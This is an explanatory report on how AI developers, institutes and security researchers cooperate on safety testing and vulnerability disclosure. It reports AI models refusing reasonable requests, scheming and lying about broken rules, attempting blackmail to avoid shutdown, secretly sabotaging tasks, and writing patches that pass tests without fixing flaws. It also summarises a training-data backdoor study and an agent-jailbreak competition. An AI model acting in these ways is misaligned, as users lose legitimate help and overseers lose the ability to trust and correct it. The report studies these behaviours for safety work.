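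When they carry out the plan, testers should put their own models through the same tests and read a sample of the answers themselves, because automatic graders make mistakes. They then send the tested company a draft, with a deadline for comments. The company can point out that the testers used an outdated version of the model or the wrong setting, and can ask them to remove details that would help an attacker. If it disagrees with the conclusions, the testers can print its reply alongside them. The testers then publish the results, the method and as much of the test material as is safe.

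### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in late August. They tested the models through programming interfaces rather than consumer products such as ChatGPT, and each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other's tests.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
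|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Existing internal tests, and 13 simulated tasks run 100 times each | Thousands of simulated conversations, hand-built scenarios and 50 automated investigations of each model |
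| Grading | Mostly automatic, with checks by hand | Mostly by Claude models |

OpenAI (2025) found the Claude models strong at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3 when an operator and a user gave conflicting instructions. The Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini.

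In the tests for invented facts, the Claude models made far fewer false statements than o3, but o3 gave more correct answers, so the ranking depends on which is counted. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their number of false statements very low. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also made up more. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. None of the models could search the web, and OpenAI notes that they all do extremely well on such questions when they can.

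In the scheming tests, which OpenAI designed with the research group Apollo Research, models faced situations in which breaking a rule would bring a better result. The testers recorded whether a model broke the rule and whether it lied about it afterwards. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates, while Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse. OpenAI warned that a few tasks could dominate the averages. For example, a model that schemes in 91% of runs of one task and never in the other 12 averages 7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7% of runs of every task. The two models would need very different fixes.

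Anthropic concentrated on the most worrying things a model might do if given the opportunity. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model sometimes flattered users, in some cases by agreeing with their delusions, and tried blackmail in some invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. o3 refused reasonable requests most often, in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

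In Anthropic's sabotage test, Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's models at secretly doing a harmful side task, but mainly because they were better at long tasks of any kind. After Anthropic corrected for this difference in general skill, o4-mini looked relatively good at sabotage.

### Why the two sets of results don't make a ranking

Both companies warned against reading the results as a contest. OpenAI developed nearly all its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. Its staff also found many of the conflicting-instruction dialogues by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed those dialogues unchanged to Claude. The tests may therefore have missed weaknesses in Claude that nobody searched for.

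Differences between the companies' products also affected the tests. OpenAI's interface lets a business give a model instructions in a "developer message". Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left these messages out of the main comparison. With the developer message restored in a test where users tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away the answers, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the main comparison understates how well those models can be made to follow a business's rules. Most of Anthropic's tests passed tools and instructions to the models as plain text, which goes against OpenAI's advice for its interface and may have held back OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests also relied on writing the start of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's interface doesn't allow outsiders to do.

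Grading also caused problems. OpenAI's main jailbreak test put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations, or roughly 1,200 attempts, and the score averaged only the most harmful tenth of the answers. If a grader wrongly marks 12 safe answers as completely harmful, the average over all 1,200 attempts falls by 0.01, but the average over the worst 120 can fall by 0.1. OpenAI staff read many answers and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and the company's own reasoning models came from grading errors. The grader had often missed refusals that Claude phrased as a polite change of subject. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, which could also have introduced bias.

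VentureBeat concluded from the two reports that reasoning models resist jailbreaks while general chat models are easier to misuse. The results mostly fit this, but in the tutor test, for example, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. The models also sometimes identified that they were being tested, and may have behaved better as a result.

The exercise was still useful to the companies. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual tests, and that the process had been fairly easy to run but would benefit from common software and standards. OpenAI's testers also noticed that o3 usually stated its plan when it was about to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid mentioning deception even while deceiving. This difference is relevant to developers that monitor models by reading their reasoning.

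### A second round that didn't happen

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a repeat of the exercise in 2026, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that they came close to arranging one. A short Chinese summary of that reporting, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each promised not to keep the other's data.

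The Chinese headline describes the talks as still under way, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a later summary that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests some possible obstacles: a tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could use the model's answers for distillation, and a competitor's written warning could become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and someone was harmed. These are an outsider's guesses, and most of these risks already existed in 2025, when the companies went ahead with testing.

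But relations between the companies had since worsened. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

The proposed terms would have limited the tests in any case. Testing only released models would have come too late to influence the decision to release them. A promise to keep no data would have eased the fear of distillation, but it would also have stopped the testers from rechecking a disputed grade. The companies could have solved this by leaving the transcripts with a neutral evaluator for a year.

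### A joint experiment on poisoned training data

Partners can also avoid judging whose model is worse by studying models they train for the research. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the poisoning study that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The three organisations tested how many harmful documents an attacker must get into a model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

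The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless hidden behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

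The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model, but the 250 that worked made up only 0.00016% of its data.

The study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for today's much larger models, or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. But it is enough to rule out, for a joint threat model, the assumption that poisoned data becomes harmless when diluted in a huge dataset.

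Training 72 language models from scratch is routine for a developer such as Anthropic, but few universities or government bodies could afford it. Without a developer, AISI and the Turing Institute would probably have had to work with smaller or fewer models, and a trend across model sizes is only convincing if the range is wide. The two institutes supplied security researchers who had no model to sell. If Anthropic had published the finding alone, competitors might have suspected it of exaggerating the danger of data that everyone collects from the internet.

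### A public competition to break AI agents

Some questions need many more testers than the partners employ. In March and April 2025 the security firm Gray Swan AI and AISI ran a public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Several developers supported it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou and colleagues described the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

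Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. However, an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 29% in ten attempts and 97% in a hundred. The organisers also collected the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it against 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably safer.

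The models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents on sale in December 2026. Competitions are also a poor way to rank models, since participants may spend far more effort on the models where they expect to win prizes. They are much better for finding weaknesses that several companies' models share. Many of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, which a company testing only its own products would not have discovered.

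The developers could provide models and money, but none would have been a credible host for a contest that included its rivals' products. Gray Swan had the platform and a community of people who enjoy this kind of work. AISI had expertise in designing and judging tests, and it did not compete in the market. The participants contributed a variety of ideas that is hard to get from a small hired team, which tends to return to what worked before.

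### When government institutes test the same model

The government AI institutes have used joint tests to find out how much results depend on the tester. They work through an international network that started in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the network's first exercise, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages. They reported that small differences in method could change the results, as could the technical adjustments people make to run a large model more cheaply. These adjustments can include compressing the model, so two institutes can test different versions of it without realising.

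Singapore led a second exercise with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The group tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of automatic graders compared with human ones also varied. A country testing alone in its own language would have missed many of these differences. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer guidelines.

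A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. Because agent testing was so new, the participants studied the methods more than the models' scores.

The institutes had no products to defend, yet small differences in set-up still led them to different results. So when OpenAI and Anthropic reach different conclusions about a model, different methods are a likelier explanation than dishonesty. Before testing each other's products, partners can measure the effect of their methods by running the same few tests on identical copies of one open-weight model. If their scores differ by five points, a five-point gap between two commercial models is little evidence that the models themselves differ.

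### What makes a joint test trustworthy

The first thing to check in a joint evaluation is who picked the tests. The company being tested knows its model best, so it can direct testers towards its weaknesses or away from them. In 2025 each company chose the tests for its rival's models, which avoided this problem, but the tests suited the tester's own technology. A better plan would combine tests from each company with a few outside tests that neither company sees in advance. The same issue will arise with the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because if that body writes the tests, the companies will in effect be choosing their own.

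A right to veto publication does more damage, because readers can't see what is missing. Suppose evaluators run ten sound tests of a company's models and find serious problems in four. If the company blocks three of those four reports, the public sees seven reports, one of which describes serious problems. The problem rate then appears to be 14% rather than 40%, even if every published report is accurate.

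Control over what outside evaluators can publish is in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a full report on an unreleased model could tell competitors a great deal, but it only justifies removing particular details and not blocking a conclusion. Evaluators can protect their work by publishing the list of planned tests before they begin, so that a missing result is obvious. They can also state how much the company removed and whether the removed material would have changed their judgement.

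Testers need access to raw data to correct mistakes. OpenAI found the errors in its jailbreak scores because its staff could read Claude's answers, and it could compare how Opus 4 and o3 deceive because it had reasoning text from both. A tester who receives only scores from the company has to trust the company's grader.

Developers can have financial influence over evaluators even without paying for a particular result. METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it would lose if they stopped cooperating. METR can partly offset this dependence by testing released models without their developers' involvement, as it did with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in early 2025.

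Research that a developer supports can still be critical of the industry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The lead researcher, from the company Theorem, did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, with co-authors from Anthropic, AISI and the training programme MATS. A mixed team makes it harder for one employer to suppress a result, though readers should still note who funded the work.

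### Whether friendly rivals go easy on each other

Two companies that test each other's models have a reason to be lenient, because each will soon read the other's report. Ehsan goes further and suggests that leading developers could end up certifying each other, which would raise costs for smaller competitors without making models much safer.

The 2025 reports give this suspicion only limited support. Anthropic publicly reported that three of the four OpenAI models it tested readily helped with simulated misuse, including requests about terrorism. One of the three, GPT-4o, was among the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic also rated o3 above its own Opus 4, which a company seeking flattering results would be unlikely to do. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused many questions and were weaker against jailbreaks. It attributed most of one gap to the grader's mistakes. That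 explanation favoured Anthropic, but OpenAI published examples of the mistakes, so readers can judge for themselves.

The reports were friendlier in tone than in their findings. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* says that each company praised the other's work and that the very different test designs make the results hard to summarise. These differences help both companies, since neither report produces a simple table that ranks one of them last. OpenAI also pointed out several times in its report that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, was better in the areas that Anthropic criticised. Criticism does fairly little harm to a company that is already replacing the models in question.

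Readers can't tell from the published reports whether either company left out its worst findings or avoided tests that might have produced them. The tests covered only public models, where outsiders could have exposed an obvious cover-up. Other researchers can already check some of the work on these models by running evaluation materials that Anthropic released. A company would be much more tempted to go easy on a rival's unreleased model, because a bad result could delay the launch and lead the rival to do the same in return. A government institute or an independent evaluator should therefore run at least part of the tests on unreleased models.

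## Coordinating repairs when AI finds flaws in other people's software

When developers test each other's models, it is clear who has to fix the flaws they find. But AI models can also find flaws in software that other people maintain, often volunteers who never joined any partnership. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Attackers can use such models too, so defenders who find a flaw have to get it repaired quickly.

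### From discovery to publication

Most security researchers follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publish it later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes one version.

Suppose a model reads a program's source code and reports that an overlong file name makes the program overwrite its own memory. This is only a candidate flaw until somebody reproduces the fault, confirms that an attacker could trigger it and judges how much damage would follow. Many candidates fail this check, for example because no attacker can reach the faulty code.

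The finder then sends the maintainer a private report with steps to reproduce the flaw, a severity rating and, if possible, a proposed patch. Anthropic labels reports of flaws first found by AI and promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It examines closed-source software only with authorisation, which avoids disputes over unauthorised testing.

The two sides then agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw from the public so that the maintainer can repair it. The embargo needs a deadline because a slow maintainer could otherwise leave users exposed indefinitely. Under Anthropic's policy, a maintainer who is making progress can get 14 extra days. If the maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator and publishes the flaw when the deadline passes.

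Once the maintainer has written and tested a patch, publication usually happens in two stages. A short advisory tells users to update, often with a CVE number, the flaw's identifier in a public catalogue. Full technical details come weeks later, to give users time to install the patch. Attackers don't always need those details, since they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a WordPress flaw about an hour and a half after its patch came out in July.

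Anthropic can also prove what it knew about a flaw without revealing it early. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company hashes its full write-up of a flaw and lists the hash in a public ledger. After the embargo, it releases the write-up, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. Attackers can uncover hashed network addresses by guessing, but nobody could guess a whole technical report word for word. However, two developers who find the same flaw will write different reports, so their hashes won't show that they found the same thing.

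### Shorter embargoes and longer queues

The usual embargo has been 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter ones for flaws that the company reports from January 1, 2027:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Embargo for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
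| Silence before Anthropic calls a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Target for flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, is also shortening its disclosure deadline. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that it will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

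A 90-day embargo assumed that a flaw would probably stay secret that long. 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change mainly because this assumption had weakened. If the chance of somebody else finding a flaw is 5% a month, the chance over three months is about 14%. At 20% a month, the three-month chance is about 49%, and a one-month embargo would reduce it to 20%. The shorter embargo only helps if the patch arrives within the month, because otherwise publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker at once.

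Different groups sometimes find the same flaw independently. In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that several flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. It also described an OpenSSL flaw that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Repairs have not kept up with reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 97. By November 2, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). Over those 164 days, the company reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even with no new reports. Some of the reports are wrong or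 trivial, so the true backlog is smaller, but many real flaws could still reach their deadlines unrepaired in early 2027.

AI can both find flaws and patch them, but it needs close supervision. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few patches did. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are weak evidence about simple ones, but a maintainer who receives an AI-written patch still has to review it.

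Unchecked reports add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he had examined 34 of them by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, so those flaws no longer get an embargo.

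Two joint projects try to ease the load on maintainers. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits and elsewhere review findings before maintainers see them, then help to write and test the patches. OpenAI reports that it starts each engagement by consulting the maintainer, and that more than 30 open-source projects had signed up by June. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which started on June 25, gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Its roughly 20 founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A single process could spare volunteers from handling the same flaw again each time another company's model finds it.

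### Project Glasswing as a partnership

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had strong hacking skills and that the company was not ready to release generally. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

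In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

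Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Beyond the credits, partners pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it generates. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but the people who must review those patches got a small share of the money.

Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. Its partners' obligations in return are less clear, and the published rules permit sharing more than they require it. At first, confidentiality agreements kept findings inside the programme. Partners had asked for this, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*, and a company with hundreds of unrepaired flaws has good reason not to publicise them. But the agreements could also stop a partner from warning outsiders who used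 the same flawed component.

In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, methods, tools and code with outside security teams, regulators, maintainers and the media, provided they follow responsible-disclosure norms (Quartz, 2026). Sharing is optional, so a partner can still repair its own products without telling anyone, and the other partners would have no way to notice.

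By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report, reports that over 100,000 flaws of all kinds were found between April and July. Outsiders can't check either figure, because partners repair most of their own software without announcing it.

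### What the ledger counts show

The public ledger covers a different set of flaws, those that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software. On November 2 it had 7,349 entries:

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 fixes as a serious failure, especially as Anthropic had added only 15 since September. Maintainers had apparently fixed just 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

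That figure is too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws, or 12% of those reported. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but a patched flaw may keep its old status in the ledger while users install the patch. The ledger and dashboard also differed in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and the dashboard showed 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched about 208 flaws in two months, rather than 15.

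Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings, so the sharp rise in duplicates reflects Anthropic's record-keeping more than the risk of rediscovery. VulnCheck also misreads this rise as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy is stronger. The company reports that 94.2% of findings were real, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms reviewed, about a sixth of its 37,966 candidates. The 94.2% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix. Of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported, 3,225 went to maintainers without that outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers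 gave those ratings to 51.3%.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since the work aims to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The counts show that maintainers have repaired a small minority of the flaws Anthropic has reported, but not whether users have installed the patches or whether somebody else would have found the flaws anyway. They also exclude the partners' repairs to their own products, so they can't show whether Glasswing as a whole succeeded.

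### Access by vetting, and what a partner should be able to demand

OpenAI began with vetting rather than a list of chosen partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) appeared in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. Everyone could use the model with standard safeguards, and defenders who passed vetting could get more help with sensitive work. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations taking part, from open-source security teams to large enterprises. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model.

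Vetting can admit far more people than a hand-picked list, including a lone researcher who would never have become a Glasswing partner, but it requires the developer to judge thousands of applicants it barely knows. Anthropic has since moved towards the same approach. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

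In both programmes one company decides who gets access and who keeps it. OpenAI reportedly withdrew several researchers' access in August 2026. A developer needs to be able to withdraw access quickly, since a stolen account with reduced safeguards would be very useful to an attacker. But a researcher who loses access during an investigation may be unable to confirm a flaw or test its patch, which leaves the software's users exposed for longer.

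A fair agreement could let the developer suspend an account immediately but require it to give reasons within, say, five working days. Someone outside the team that made the decision should hear appeals. Whatever happens to its account, the partner should keep its findings, be free to report them to maintainers, and have limited access to finish disclosures already under way. If the partner competes with the developer, as Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic, the agreement should also bar the developer's product staff from seeing what the partner scans.

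A partner should be able to continue its work with another company's model, because even a generous contract can't guarantee access. In June, for example, the government shut down Mythos 5. Calif, a security firm that uses AI to find software flaws, worked on the programming language PHP with only generally available models.

### Whether selective access favours large firms

Quartz reports that lawmakers have criticised Glasswing for leaving smaller organisations behind. Others have raised competition-law objections. Most launch partners are among the world's richest technology companies and already employ large security teams. Meserole told Congress that AI-assisted attacks would probably hit small and poorly funded operators hardest, including those in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Many of these operators were not previously worth a skilled attacker's time.

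Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software everyone else depends on. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a village clinic that runs the software benefits without using Mythos itself. Anthropic agrees that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools. But it wrote in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security programme for defenders who lack resources.

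The reply is convincing for widely used software, but not for a clinic with a badly configured server or a scheduling program that only 30 clinics use. The clinic also still needs somebody to install the patches. Large partners also learn of flaws in their own products months before their smaller competitors can search theirs. Admitting the suppliers that serve small operators, as Anthropic began to do in June, probably helps more people per place than admitting the operators themselves.

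### The US coordination group

The US government's answer to overlapping discoveries is the group behind Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it announced in July 2026 under President Trump's June order. The order also gave the Office of the National Cyber Director and the NSA a role in setting up the group. Insurance Journal reports that AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, are to tell each other about flaws they find, coordinate their responses and avoid duplicating work.

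The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name the developers involved, and the government does not appear to have since published a list of members, the number of flaws the group has handled or the number of repairs that followed. A group like this could compare reports from rival developers and send the maintainer only one of any that overlap, which isn't possible with public hashes. To judge whether it does this, outsiders would need at least the number of reports it receives, the share that overlap and the median time to a patch.

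### The PHP embargo

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP severely strained an embargo. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP, and either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI funded through Patch the Planet. Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws some weeks later.

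PHP's security team planned to release patches on October 21. The day before, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' CVE numbers and the range of affected versions. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post got the release date and the severity score wrong. But attackers could still learn from it that there was a serious flaw somewhere in code that anyone can read. PHP's team confirmed that patches were coming and reserved the right to release them sooner if details became public or attacks began.

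The EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to prepare, and some sites acted before the patches were available. The Wikimedia Foundation took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports, and the BBC temporarily limited access to its site, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The patches came out on October 21 as planned.

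Attempts to exploit the flaws began before the forum post. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) dates an attempt that Amazon recorded to four days before the release, about three days before the post. Either information had leaked earlier or somebody else had found a flaw. Amazon may have recognised the attempt only later, once it knew what to look for. If Amazon had recognised it at the time and told PHP's team, its report would have met the team's condition for releasing early. Partners in an embargo could give a few companies that see a lot of internet traffic enough detail to watch for attacks, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

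By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The warnings and shutdowns may have helped, though break-ins can go undetected for months.

At least seven weeks passed between Calif's discovery and the patches. If Calif reported the flaw straight away, a 30-day embargo would have ended before the repair was ready, even with a 14-day extension. Anthropic's new policy allows longer for exceptionally complex repairs, and maintainers of software as widely used as PHP should probably ask for the extra time when they receive the first report.

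## What competition law allows

Competition authorities have little reason to object to an embargo on a software flaw, an agreement about when to disclose it. But if rival developers agreed on when to release their next models, customers could sue them for three times their losses. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) treats these agreements differently because coordinating model releases limits what customers can buy. Most sharing of threat information resembles an embargo, but a developer's lawyers can't always tell which agreements a court would allow.

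### Agreements in restraint of trade

The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It covers only agreements, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model or ban a customer doesn't breach it. However, an agreement needn't be in writing, and courts can infer one from what companies said and did.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can then argue that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them develop a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

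Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Price-fixing and limits on output are the usual examples. The Supreme Court's reason, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), is that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Whether a court treats an agreement this way often decides the case.

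Competitors can also break competition law just by exchanging information. If one developer knows that another won't release a new model before March, it has less reason to hurry its own, even though neither has promised anything. A plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement. But in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that exchanges between competitors can make a market more competitive, so courts apply the rule of reason to the exchange itself. They consider how many firms the market has, whether the information concerns future plans, and whether it identifies individual companies. Exchanging business plans is especially risky in frontier AI because it has few large developers.

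Private plaintiffs can collect triple damages. If an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, they would lose $120 million, and the court would triple that to $360 million. Plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, which then can't make the others contribute. Even a 2% chance of such a judgment has an expected cost of $7.2 million, before legal fees. This expected cost is part of c, the cost of sharing in the game between rivals.

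### Three cases

The legal risk rises as each company gives up more of its freedom to decide for itself:

| What the rivals do | What each still decides alone | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share the text of a jailbreak | Whether and how to repair its model | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Share lists of suspicious accounts | Whether to block each account | Rule of reason, fairly low risk |
| Promise to block every account that either flags | Nothing about those accounts | Possible outright condemnation as a boycott |
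| Agree to hold back new models | Nothing about release until the agreed date | Probable outright condemnation |

**Sharing attack samples.** A plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition if a developer sent its rivals a jailbreak, its success rate and the date of the first attack, and nobody promised anything in return. Each recipient would decide whether to repair its own model, and customers would get safer products.

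When an organisation sends its rivals a note about a jailbreak, the risk comes from the other information it includes. If the sender mentions that the jailbreak also works on a model due in March, its rivals learn a release date. Removing the model's name and release date therefore protects the sender both legally and commercially.

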